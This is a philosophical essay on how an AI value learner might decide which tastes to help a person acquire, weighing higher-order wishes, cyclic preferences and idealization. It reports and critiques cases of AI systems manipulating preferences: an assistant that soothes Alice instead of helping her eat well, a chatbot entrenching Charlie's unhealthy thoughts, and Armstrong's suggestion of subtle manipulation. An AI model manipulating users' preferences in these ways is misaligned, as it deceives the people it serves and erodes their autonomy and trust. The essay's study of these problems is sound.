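Someone who cares about enjoyment can accept all this and still think Dana would be better off as R or M. She is the one who will live through these evenings, and R and M each enjoy their favourite activity more than B enjoys television. The argument is strongest if Dana has thought about her tastes and is indifferent, because she could have more enjoyable evenings without giving up any taste she wants to keep.

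But comparing enjoyment doesn't settle the choice between R and M, who are tied, and it would also mean preferring the gambler to B. It also relies on comparing one self's points with another's, which can lead to odd results. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person rates being left alone 5 and an AI's interference 0. The interference turns them into someone who rates being left alone 25 and interference 20, and they return to their old self whenever the AI stops. Both selves would rather be left alone, but a system that adds up enjoyment over time will keep interfering, because 20 is more than 5. Carroll and colleagues think it should respect what the two selves agree on.

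#### Choosing by objective goods

A standard of objective goods can distinguish the runner from the gambler. Fitness and an ear for music might count as worth having, and a passion for slot machines might not. Kirwin defends the view that even tastes can respond to real value, and that people differ in which kinds of value they can perceive. Mark Rothko's paintings once looked to Kirwin like big red squares, but later they seemed to have always had a depth that Kirwin had been unable to see. People can also lose this ability. Kirwin used to enjoy art-house films but now mostly watches crime series, and regards the change as a loss, although the crime series are worth something too.

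On this view, Dana could be missing something without being mistaken. Kirwin compares such a person to a colour-blind person, who can't see certain things but isn't thereby wrong about colour. This is a good reply to the argument from Ronnie and Bradley, because it shows that two people can differ without either being mistaken, even if each is missing something real.

Kirwin's account is less helpful for deciding what to do. A devoted gambler might also feel that they had discovered the appeal of slot machines, so the feeling of discovery can't show that a taste responds to real value. Kirwin argues only that such value is compatible with people having different tastes, not that it exists. Kirwin also doubts that every comparison between values has an answer, so running and classical music could both be good without either being better for Dana. A new taste can also crowd out something else.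 Kirwin suspects that learning to appreciate opera fully would mean losing some grip on socialist commitments.

A designer who wrote a list of objective goods into the system would also risk paternalism. Carroll and colleagues imagine a tired woman on the couch, scrolling on her phone, who doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into a workout, she becomes energetic and wants more nudges. She may still have been right to want to be left alone, so the energetic woman isn't necessarily her better self.

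Both standards are safer for choosing what to offer Dana than for choosing what kind of person she should become. Using forecasts of enjoyment and a short list of widely accepted goods, the system could suggest a free concert instead of a slot machine. If Dana went and said she had no wish to enjoy it more, the system could put the television back on.

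## When wishes about tastes conflict

The selection rule works well for Dana because she has one clear ranking of the people she could become. Other people may want to acquire two tastes but have time for only one, be fond of a taste they wish to lose, or dislike the reasons behind their wishes.

### Two wishes for one free hour

Suppose Dana's ranking were less clear. She has three aims in mind when she thinks about which self to become, and each produces a different ranking.

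| Aim | Ranking | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Health | R, M, B | R runs, M at least walks to concerts, and B sits at home |
| Culture | M, B, R | M listens closely, B watches some good films, and R is too tired for either |
| Ease | B, R, M | B needs no training, R needs only shoes, and M has to study |

If each aim gets one vote, R beats M on health and ease, and M beats B on health and culture. But B beats R on culture and ease, so the comparisons form a circle. The selection rule follows the self with the highest $W$, and no numbers can satisfy

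$$W(R) > W(M) > W(B) > W(R)$$

A system that compared two selves at a time might not detect the cycle. If it asked Dana about R and M first, then compared the winner with B, it would end up with B. Starting with M and B would lead to R, and starting with B and R would lead to M. Whoever set the order of the questions would therefore determine which taste Dana acquired.

A system that kept moving Dana towards whichever self she preferred to her present one would do worse. Starting from B, it would give her three months of music, then three months of running, then television again. In the simple model of her year, those quarters score 3, 2 and 4, for a total of 9. Television for all three quarters would have scored 18.

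Researchers have long suspected that real preferences can be circular. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory can't represent many people's economic preferences even approximately, because it requires anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z as well. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed simple lotteries using the fact that three lotteries can form a circle in which each is likely to pay more than the next. For some of these lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered whether consistent but variable preferences could have produced it. Lotteries are very different from tastes, but Dana's three aims have a similar structure.

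Asking her on many evenings and taking the majority answer would not remove the cycle. If she were equally likely to have health, culture or ease in mind each time, she would choose R over M, M over B, and B over R, each two times in three.

#### Ways out of the circle

Dana may care more about some aims than others, so the value learner could weight them. Suppose a self gets 2 points for coming first on an aim, 1 for coming second and 0 for coming third. If the weights on health, culture and ease are $h$, $c$ and $e$, the totals are

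$$R = 2h + e \qquad M = h + 2c \qquad B = c + 2e$$

With equal weights, all three selves tie. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, R gets 1.2, M gets 1.1 and B gets 0.7. Moving just 0.05 from health to culture puts M ahead of R, by 1.15 to 1.1. The points also count the gap between first and second place the same as the gap between second and third, though Dana may not believe they matter equally. If she put more than half the weight on a single aim, the system could follow that aim's ranking, because the other two together would always weigh less.

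A mixed schedule avoids the choice, but it can go badly. In the simple model, each new taste replaces the last, so alternating quarters of running and music would score 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 11, compared with 24 for television. This score is too low, since learning to like music doesn't have to make anyone dislike running. Dana could also split each week between the two, but if each taste needs frequent practice, she might spend a year on both without acquiring either.

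Postponing one wish works better if the other has a deadline. If Dana has entered a race in the spring, the music course can wait until summer, although she may no longer want to take it once she has become R. Postponing both leaves her watching television, which is what B wants.

The remaining option is to let Dana decide, but Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, describe the risk that people with cyclic preferences will be paralysed when they have more than two options. The value learner could make the decision easier by showing Dana the table and asking which of the aims she cares about. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone may want to flick away a crumb but not mind if the desire disappeared, whereas people who care about something also want to go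 on wanting it. If Dana would happily lose her interest in ease, the value learner can drop that aim. This breaks the cycle, because B now loses to M and no longer beats R. R and M are tied, and Dana can reasonably pick either.

If she keeps all three aims, then whichever self she chooses, she will prefer another on two of them. The system should tell her this before she starts, so that she doesn't take her first regret as a sign that she chose wrongly.

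### A wish against a taste she enjoys

Dana has enjoyed television for years, and she would lose some of that enjoyment if she became R. The selection rule still gives priority to her wish to like running. It is not obvious why that wish should count for more than her actual liking for television, when both are her own attitudes.

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raised this problem for Frankfurt's early theory, which used second-order volitions to explain which desires are truly a person's own. Watson argued that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". He added that someone could have several second-order desires and not care which prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which first-order desire prevails.

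Watson thought the important distinction was between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good about doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. People usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. If Dana judges that running is worthwhile, that judgment gives her a reason to run and a reason to want her desire to run to prevail. Her second-order wish has authority only because of the judgment behind it. Gilbert Harman's *Desired Desires* (1993) also resists Lewis's equation of valuing something with wanting to want it.

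#### Counting desires without ranking them

Another response is to count both Dana's wish and her enjoyment. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, defends a theory on which people do well to the extent that they get what they want. The theory includes first-order and second-order desires alike, and it uses people's actual desires, not idealized ones. "Wanting" something can mean only being disposed to try to get it, or it can mean finding it genuinely appealing, and Heathwood argues that only the second kind of wanting matters for well-being.

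Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month resisting constant cravings. At every moment he most wants not to smoke, and he doesn't, yet the month is miserable. If he then died of an unrelated aneurysm, quitting would have made his life worse. Heathwood concludes that satisfying the smoker's desire to quit should not make the month count as a good one, because that desire rests on prudence and not smoking has little appeal to him in itself.

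Dana's first months of running could be similar. She might get through every run because she wants to acquire the taste, but that would not make the runs good for her, and the value learner should count them against acquiring it. If the thought of loving running genuinely appeals to her, that attraction counts too, but Heathwood's theory gives no reason to let it override her attraction to television merely because it is higher-order.

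This is a fair way to think about how well Dana's life goes, but it doesn't replace the selection rule. Each new taste would bring its own attractions, and the value learner would still have to decide which of them to create.

#### Frankfurt on accepting a desire

Frankfurt's later work gives a different reason not to count every desire. In lectures given in 2004 and published in 2005, he denies that having a desire always gives a person a reason to satisfy it. Instead, it gives them the problem of whether to identify with the desire. He imagines suddenly wanting to kill his beloved son. He would have no reason to do it, not even a weak one outweighed by stronger reasons, because he disowns the desire completely. He calls such a desire "externalized" and gives it no place among his priorities.

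On this view, higher-order attitudes, unlike ordinary desires, determine which desires enter the comparison. But this helps Dana's wish less than it may seem to. Holton (2009) points out in *Identification* that the attitude Frankfurt means is acceptance, which doesn't require endorsement. Frankfurt says that people may accept their desires with approval or in weary resignation. Dana can accept that she likes television while wishing that she also liked running. Her liking for television then keeps its place among her priorities, and the value learner still has to weigh it.

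Watson illustrates the difference with two men who give up sex. One decides that celibacy would make his life more fulfilling, but admits that he is giving up something good. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in giving them up. The value learner could similarly ask Dana whether she would lose anything if television came to bore her. If she says yes, it should look for a way to help her enjoy running that preserves as much of her enjoyment of television as possible, such as the slower plan that would leave her rating for television at 6.

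A "no" would not always be a good sign. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters (2016) recounts an objection by David Velleman based on Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but repressed the hatred. Velleman suggests that this effort to disown an emotion, which resembles Frankfurt's remedy for inner conflict, made him ill. Frankfurt answers that repressing a desire hides it from consciousness, whereas disowning one need not. That answers the charge that the two are identical, but someone who has worked hard to disown a pleasure may still be a poor judge of what they would lose.

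### When the wish looks worse than the taste

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that people identify the true self with whatever draws a person towards the good, even when a higher-order desire opposes it. In his example, Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, so that she can fit in with friends who use the drug. Few people would say that her true self is the part that wants to lose the aversion. Knobe argues that addiction examples mislead philosophers into siding with the higher-order desire, because an addict's wish to stop is usually also the good desire.

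Knobe also describes a student who loves one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she ought to study another. Neither subject is obviously better. Most people say that her unreflective love belongs more to her true self. Their answer removes one of the easiest arguments for giving Dana's wish priority, since running, music and television are more like two university subjects than like heroin and sobriety. It doesn't show that the student should follow her unreflective love, because people can be wrong about what matters and "true self" is a vague phrase.

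An over-scrupulous man who loves music may come to believe that such pleasures are sinful and wish he didn't enjoy it. Someone with an eating disorder may enjoy food and wish to find it disgusting. A value learner that always sided with the higher-order wish would help them get rid of these pleasures.

The selection rule does not require this, because it covers wishes to start enjoying something, and these are wishes to stop. There is a good reason to treat the two differently. If Dana fails to enjoy running, she notices and can give up, but once the man has lost his love of music, he has no similar warning that the plan has gone wrong, because he no longer feels the pleasure he gave up. Still, a system can't refuse every wish to lose a taste, because some are sensible, such as a gambler's wish to find slot machines dull.

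Watson observes that people can absorb attitudes from their upbringing, express them in moral language and feel guilty when they violate them, without believing on reflection that the attitudes are justified. For example, someone may recoil from divorce while seeing no reason to stay married. On this account, if the scrupulous man admits in a calm moment that he sees nothing wrong with music, his wish comes only from habitual guilt, and the value learner should not help him act on it.

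Watson's remarks on appetite also explain what the person with an eating disorder might lose. People value eating for more than nourishment, and most would be sorry to lose their hunger and live on tasteless capsules, because they value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. But someone who is ill may calmly and sincerely deny this. They may meet Watson's test for valuing thinness and disown their pleasure in food as completely as Frankfurt disowns the desire to kill his son.

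Here neither the order of the desire nor the person's commitment to it gives the right answer. A designer needs a separate limit on harm, so that the system refuses to help and encourages the person to get medical care. That limit reflects the designer's judgment about what is bad for people, and it is better to admit this than to claim that the person's "real" second-order preference was something else. The limit can also be narrow. A rule against helping people damage their health would stop the system from teaching someone to hate food, but would leave Dana free to prefer Beethoven to exercise.

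### A wish about a wish

Suppose Dana realizes she began wanting to love running soon after her most successful colleagues took it up, and she wishes status had less influence on her ambitions. Her wish is a third-order preference, a preference about which second-order preferences to have.

If the highest order always wins, her third-order wish cancels her wish to enjoy running, and she goes back to television. But she might then suspect that her contempt for status is a kind of snobbery, and wish that she didn't have it. Each new objection would reverse the system's choice:

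| Highest order considered | Dana's attitude | What the system would choose |
|---|---|---|
| First | She prefers television to running | Television |
| Second | She wishes she preferred running | Running |
| Third | She wishes she did not have that wish | Television |
| Fourth | She wishes her ambitions didn't embarrass her | Running |

A person can have a preference about any of their preferences, so the idea of higher-order preferences includes no stopping point. In 1971, Frankfurt argued that a person can stop by committing decisively to a first-order desire, and that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson called this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to ask about the next order up.

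Frankfurt later compared the process to checking a sum. A person could recalculate forever, but they can reasonably stop once the answers agree and they have no reason to expect a different one. By this standard, Dana can stop reflecting when she has no remaining conflict or doubt about her wish and further reflection would only confirm it. In 1992, Frankfurt called this state satisfaction. A person is satisfied when they have no tendency to change their condition, which does not require another desire or decision.

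Peeters thinks that satisfaction is too weak a test and conflicts with Frankfurt's own view that persons take an active part in forming their wills. Dana, for example, may have no tendency to change anything simply because she is tired after a long day and twenty questions about her motives. In *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, Taylor makes the more basic objection that the account still relies on the person's own attitudes to their desires.

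Frankfurt's comparison with a sum still gives a value learner a workable rule for ending an interview. The learner can stop asking when Dana's answers agree on several days and she raises no new doubt. It should fix this rule in advance, because otherwise it could select an answer by choosing the order of desire at which to stop.

The regress can often be avoided. Dana objects to one reason for her wish, but she may still endorse the wish itself. The value learner can ask whether she would still like to enjoy running if no colleague ever found out. If she would, her objection removes the part of her wish that came from status and leaves the part that came from wanting to enjoy a run. The learner then needs some way to compare wishes of different orders to judge whether the remaining part is strong enough to act on.

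### Combining preferences by weight

Armstrong, whose earlier work let higher-order preferences take precedence, later set out a research agenda that uses weights instead. The aim is to build one utility function for a person at a particular time out of preferences that are often incomplete and contradictory. Armstrong starts with "partial preferences", which are comparisons that a person makes in their own mental model of a situation while keeping everything else fixed. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" is one example. The procedure then has four main steps:

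1. Find the person's partial preferences and how intense each one is, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change their mind.
2. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations that the person has not considered.
3. Combine the preferences about preferences, starting with the highest order, and use the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below.
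4. Put the preferences on a common scale and combine them, usually by adding them up.

Higher-order preferences can only adjust the weights of lower-order ones, so a weak higher-order wish need not override a strong ordinary desire. In Armstrong's example, a vague wish to conform to a formal standard of behaviour should not override a strong love for a particular person.

We can see how this works by giving Dana's wishes invented strengths. Let television start with a weight of 6 and running with a weight of 2, as in her ratings. Suppose her wish to enjoy running is strong enough to add three times running's original weight, and her dislike of status-seeking reduces that wish by a fraction $t$. The weight of running is then

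$$2\,[1 + 3(1 - t)]$$

If Dana has no objection to her wish, $t$ is 0 and running scores 8, which beats television. If an objection removes half of her wish, running scores 5 and television wins. They tie when $t$ is one third. So a third-order wish can change the result without automatically deciding it, and a fourth-order doubt would only change $t$.

Armstrong adds some preferences together, but adding preferences about what kind of person to be can sacrifice one part of a person's identity entirely to satisfy another. For these, Armstrong considers a "smooth minimum", which gives the most weight to the least satisfied preference. Suppose Dana wants to be both active and cultured. A life of running scores 8 for active and 2 for cultured, a life of music scores 2 and 8, and a mixed life scores 5 and 5. All three total 10, but the mixed life has the highest minimum, so the smooth minimum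 favours it if Dana can find a mixed schedule that works.

#### Where the weights come from

The result depends heavily on the weights, which the agenda does not fully determine. The weights start from how intensely the person holds each preference. Armstrong would reduce the weight of preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations, where people's concepts may no longer apply. *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, a short note written for the agenda, suggests copying how people trade their preferences against each other instead of choosing a formula in advance. The system would estimate what Dana would give up for a little more health or culture at different levels of each, smooth out the noise, and let her higher-order preferences constrain the result in situations far from her present life.

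This is better than having the designer pick the numbers, but Dana may wish to change the trade-offs she makes. If she always skips a run when a new series comes out, copying that behaviour gives television a high weight, and her wish must then be strong enough to correct it. The designer must also decide how strong a wish must be before it can alter the method of combination itself. Armstrong admits such choices are somewhat arbitrary, and hopes that many different ones would lead to an acceptable result.

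Preferences that refer to themselves pose a harder technical problem. "I want simple values" is itself a simple value, so it could keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong avoids most of these loops by ordering preferences and letting each affect only those below it, but leaves some self-referential preferences as an open problem.

#### What critics replied

When Armstrong published these ideas, one commenter worried that many people have terrible preferences about their preferences, so a system that used them could produce terrible values. Armstrong answered that ordinary preferences should get more weight in those cases, which would protect the person who enjoys food but wishes they didn't. But somebody has to recognize that the wish is terrible before the system can reduce its weight, and the weights the person gives their own preferences may not reveal this.

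The same commenter doubted that machine learning could extend partial preferences to every situation, as the second step requires. Someone may value conscious experiences that feel good without knowing how to tell which physical systems have them. Armstrong agreed that standard methods could not yet do this, but thought the difficulty arose earlier, when the system works out what a person's concepts refer to. Dana's case is easier because running and music are familiar, though even she may not know whether "culture" includes a good television drama.

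Another commenter argued that a person has no hidden set of actual preferences against which the system could check its answer. Armstrong largely accepted this and described the utility function as something the system constructs rather than discovers. For Dana, this means that a 5 for running and a 6 for television would be the output of a procedure that could reasonably have produced 6 and 5, rather than evidence of what she wanted all along.

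Armstrong expected people to resist being told what they really prefer, and suggested that designers confident that the utility function was fairly safe might want the system to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A commenter objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less and rebel more. The objection is right, and the small margin in Dana's case makes it stronger. If television scores one point higher and she still wants to go for a run, the system should show her how it weighted her dislike of status-seeking and let her change the weight.

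## When the wish itself is a product of experience

Most of Dana's friends run and talk about races over lunch, and after a few years of this she has come to wish she enjoyed running too. If her closest friends had played in a string quartet, she would probably have wished to become M, the keen listener. The selection rule would then have led her to classical music by the same steps that now lead her to running.

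The rule relies on Dana's wish because different trial histories would leave her with conflicting preferences. But her life up to tonight is also a trial history, and a different life would have given her a different wish.

### How experience shapes a wish

Hoff and Stiglitz (2016), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, compare three models of a decision-maker. Standard economics assumes a rational actor, and early behavioural economics assumed a less rational one who can be swayed by the context of the moment. Some recent work describes an "enculturated actor", whose preferences and even perceptions depend on the social settings they are used to and on the categories, identities and stories of their culture. Measuring Dana's wish on several evenings helps to correct for her mood, but not for her culture, which is the same every evening.

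Upbringing provides many of these categories before a person can assess them. If Dana's parents divided people into the active and the lazy, she learned that being a runner was good long before she tried running. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that conditions early in life shape people's core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. They add that some of this shaping is deliberate. Aristotle thought that moral education should train people's desires through habit, and many schools still try to do this.

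Scarcity can shape people's wishes without their noticing. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, and contrasts it with character planning, in which people deliberately try to change what they want. Dana's wish to enjoy running is character planning, but adaptation may have narrowed the options she considered. If her family could never afford concerts and told her that such music was for other people, she may have stopped wishing to love it. She would then rank R above M partly because M once seemed out of reach.

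Being short of money or time can also affect wishes more directly. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that scarcity makes people give more weight to urgent needs and less to the long term. Someone with two jobs may value music as much as anyone but not wish to acquire a taste that takes six months to develop.

Markets shape wishes because companies profit from some tastes more than others. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George argues that markets give people too many desires that they would prefer not to have. A factory that doesn't have to pay for its smoke produces too much of it, and a company that makes people crave its snacks doesn't have to compensate those who would rather not have the craving. George uses people's second-order preferences to explain what is wrong with this. His explanation works well when advertising creates a taste without changing which tastes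 the person wants to have. But advertising can also create the wish for a taste. An advertisement for running shoes that shows a calm, admired woman on an empty beach at dawn may make Dana want to be a runner without making her enjoy running.

A value learner can also influence the wishes it learns from. Kanwal and Tran begin with a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan over a weekend because of YouTube's recommendations. In their model, they separate what an AI system does, such as suggesting a run, from how it presents information and options, because training determines the first and designers determine the second. Either could affect Dana's wish. If the home screen always showed her friends' runs at the top, she might come to wish she enjoyed running even if the system never suggested a run.

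### When an origin counts against a wish

Every wish has an origin, so having one can't by itself discredit a wish. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a more selective test, under which we should distrust an influence that would have worked regardless of its content. The influence of Dana's friends fails this test, because she would have picked up whatever enthusiasm they had. But Carlsmith points out that love for one's family or home town fails it too. People would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, but few conclude from this that they should stop loving their own.

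Dana's friends also give her good reasons for the wish. She has seen up close what enjoying running is like, and if she learns to enjoy it, she will have company on Saturdays and people to ask about her sore knee. M, by contrast, would have to go to concerts alone. If Dana's friends all moved abroad, her wish might weaken, which would be sensible because she would have lost part of what made the taste attractive.

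The origin of a wish counts against it more if the person would disown the wish on learning where it came from. Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from a desire to impress her friend. The value learner could therefore tell Dana that, with musical friends, she would probably have wished to become M. If she says that she is glad to have her actual friends, her current wish stands. But the people who have adapted most thoroughly may be the least troubled to learn where their wishes came from. Someone who learned as a child that concerts were for other people may still have no interest in them after agreeing that this is the reason.

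Elster's work suggests a test that relies less on what people say about themselves. If someone has learned that they dislike an option, making it available again should not change their mind, but a preference that adapted to the option's absence may reverse. The system could find Dana cheap tickets and a companion for a few concerts. If she soon ranked M above R, her earlier ranking probably reflected what she thought she could have. But a few concerts may produce only a short-lived enthusiasm, or may be too little to undo thirty years of adaptation, so the test can fail in both directions. Adaptation is also not always a mistake. A runner with ruined knees who stops longing for marathons and wishes to love swimming has adapted to a real limit, and would gain nothing by reviving the old wish.

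The system's own influence raises a further problem, because it weakens the evidence that the system relies on. Suppose that half of people like Dana would wish to enjoy running without any encouragement, and that a neutral question is as revealing as the offer of a free month of runs: 80% of these people say yes, compared with 20% of the others. Now suppose that the system first spends a month showing everyone cheerful videos of runners, and the figures rise to 95% and 80%. The probability that Dana would have had the wish anyway, which would have been 80% after a yes to the neutral question, is now only

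$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

Dana's answer now shows almost nothing about what she would have wished without the videos. The wish they produced could still be worth having, but the system can't use it to justify the videos.

### Idealizing the wish as well

The obvious fix is for the value learner to work out what Dana would wish if she had spent time with both runners and musicians and nobody had tried to sell her anything, and to use that instead of what she wishes tonight.

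But she would have to meet one group first. If she spent six months among the runners, she might be training for a race by the time she met the musicians. If she began with the musicians, she might spend her Saturdays with the runners wishing she were at a rehearsal. The first Dana would wish to become R and the second to become M. Their disagreement has the same structure as the one between R and M that the wish was meant to settle. Removing the influence of friends would not produce a neutral judge either, because a Dana who had never had any friends would be an odd person to consult about her life.

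Carlsmith shows how general this problem is in a critique of the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. Anyone who holds this view has to say which idealization counts, and Carlsmith considers three ways to choose: without reference to the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by the attitudes they would have if idealized.

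#### Indeterminacy

A mind that could hold all the facts would be very unlike a human one. This is a problem for full information as a standard, even if the standard seems not to depend on anyone's attitudes. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but can't explain why to the ordinary Carlsmith. It may have discovered something precious, or its values may have become alien.

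Order may matter here too, as it does for R and M. In a more ordinary example, an altruist learns that a novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She will think the novel opened her eyes if her idealization includes reading it, and regard it as a kind of brainwashing otherwise. Dana's view of six months among musicians could likewise depend on whether her idealization includes them.

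The person's actual attitudes don't settle the matter, because most people have no definite plan for working out their values. Their answers about how to reflect may depend on the weather or on which books they read first. Dana might say on Monday that she trusts her judgment most after a long walk, and on Thursday that she trusts it most after talking to her sister. If the system treated her present view as final, she would have no way to discover that it was mistaken.

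#### Circularity

The last option is to let the idealized person choose the idealization. This is circular, because we would need to have chosen an idealization already to know what that person would choose. It is also not enough for an idealized self to approve of the process that produced her, because that approval is too easy to arrange. Carlsmith observes that someone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you grateful for it.

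Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose your values are whatever ten copies of you would conclude after thinking for a thousand years. We can ask why there should be only ten copies, or whether another group should check their reasoning, and the same questions apply to every larger group.

#### Passivity

Carlsmith's third objection is that the view makes people too passive. Suppose Dana has all the information and asks herself what to value. According to the theory, she should value whatever she would value with full information. But she already has full information, so this doesn't answer her question. At some point, someone has to decide what to value without copying the decision of a better-placed self.

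Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves through such choices, and that they can treat their idealized selves as advisers without having to obey them. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self, even if every method of idealization led to it. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't fully worked out how such a choice can be more than arbitrary.

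The argument is persuasive about the choice between R and M, but it doesn't make every choice equally open. Carlsmith accepts that different idealized selves may agree on a lot. Hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks, for example. Dana would probably also reject becoming an online gambler under most ways of informing her. The value learner can use this agreement to rule some selves out, then show Dana how R and M would live and let her decide between them.

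A reply to Carlsmith suggests improving the judge in small steps, each of which the previous judge approves, and Carlsmith thinks this is a reasonable version of the idea. For example, Dana might let the person she will be in a month decide about the following month. But many small steps, each acceptable to the person taking it, can lead to a result the first person would have refused. Someone who raises their bets by a dollar a week could become a serious gambler.

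### Judging before the change, after it, or both

Even without a perfect judge, a value learner needs a rule for which of Dana's opinions to count. It could use her wish before her tastes change, her opinion afterwards, or both.

#### Only the present wish

Judging only by initial preferences causes lock-in. It would keep Dana in front of the television, and it can entrench preferences that look much worse than hers. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this by reversing the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the best policy would be to draw him back in, although he would now object. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he approves of his own unhealthy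 patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

The selection rule can run into the same problem. Suppose Dana joins a choir in the spring and begins to wish she were M. A system that still followed her January wish would fill her free evenings with runs and might suggest she skip rehearsals. Asking her again would help only if the system had not already changed her answer. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining a system on updated preferences may not be enough, since a person who is locked in may ask to stay that way. After three months of running, Dana might well say she wants to remain R.

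#### Only later approval

Judging a change by what Dana thinks afterwards avoids holding her to an old wish, but it rewards any change she ends up approving of. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that calming her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well, so it calms her worries instead. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, although she would have been horrified if she had foreseen this.

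Kanwal and Tran include later approval as one of several constraints on a system that tries to improve a person's well-being. They call this one reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be everything that happens up to time $T$, including changes in the person, and let $\theta_T$ be the person's preferences at that time. $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied they then are with what happened, and it is high if they would have preferred a readily available alternative. The constraint limits this dissatisfaction to a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$:

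$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Kanwal and Tran leave the exact form of $D_{\text{refl}}$ open. A simple choice for Dana is the number of points by which her best possible year beats her actual one, as she rates them both at the end:

| Dana's year | Self at the end | Her rating of the year | Her rating of the best year | Dissatisfaction |
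|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | B | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Running | R | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Classical music | M | 32 | 32 | 0 |

All three years pass the test, even if the tolerance is zero, because each self endorses the year that produced her. A year of playing slot machines would also pass, since the gambler's ratings match R's.

The result also depends on when the system asks. In the second week of running, Dana still has B's tastes and would rather have watched television, but by the end of the first quarter she has become R and has no complaints. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraint depends on the choice of $T$ and mention that a designer could require approval over a longer period instead. A designer would also have to decide how to find out what the person thinks, which parts of the past count as open to revision, and how to combine the person's short-term wants with their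 longer-term commitments.

#### Limiting the influence

Kanwal and Tran don't rely on later approval alone. Another of their constraints, bounded influence, limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention. If $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline, a plan must satisfy

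$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

where $B_{\max}$ is a budget for the whole period and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step.

We can measure the distance between two selves by adding up the differences in their ratings. Dana starts as B. R rates television 2 points lower than B does and running 5 points higher, so R is 7 points from B. M is 8 points from B. If we add the distance after each quarter, a year as R uses 28 points of the budget and a year as M uses 32. A budget of 30 would allow running and forbid music, for a reason that would mean nothing to Dana. It would also allow the gambler, who is 7 points from B, like R.

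The limit does favour gentler plans. If Dana came to rate running 7 and kept her other ratings, she would be only 4 points from B. But the limit doesn't distinguish a change she asked for from one she didn't. Setting it to zero doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues examine an objective that requires a person's tastes to develop exactly as they would have without the system, and in most of their examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

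Kanwal and Tran also require that a system not be expected to increase a person's factual errors about things that influence their preferences. This would exclude a plan that made Dana love slot machines by persuading her that she was due a win, but not one that left her well informed and keen to gamble anyway. They accept that comparing someone with a baseline of no intervention is not enough if that person's preferences were already developing under discrimination or addiction. In those cases, protecting the person's agency may require the system to intervene. A designer then has to judge which changes are improvements, and the wish looked useful because it seemed to help with that kind of judgment.

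#### Weighing the two outlooks

Instead of choosing between the earlier and later judge, a system could give weight to both. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, use such a weighting to explain how people adopt worldviews that shape their judgments of their own experiences. In their theory, a person considering a new outlook judges the life it would lead to partly by that outlook and partly by the one they have now. If $a$ is what they would do under the new outlook, they value it at

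$$(1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{new}}(a) + \lambda\, r_{\text{current}}(a)$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how flexible the person is. Someone with a $\lambda$ of 1 judges only by their current outlook, and someone with a $\lambda$ of 0 judges only by the new one.

Suppose B considers becoming R, ignoring the months of training. R rates running 8 and B rates it 3, so the change is worth $8(1-\lambda) + 3\lambda$, or $8 - 5\lambda$. Staying with television is worth 6, so B will change if $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and stay if it is above. Becoming M is worth the same as becoming R, so the weighting gives her no reason to pick one over the other. Once she is R, becoming M is also worth $8 - 5\lambda$, which is less than the 8 she already gets from running unless $\lambda$ is 0.

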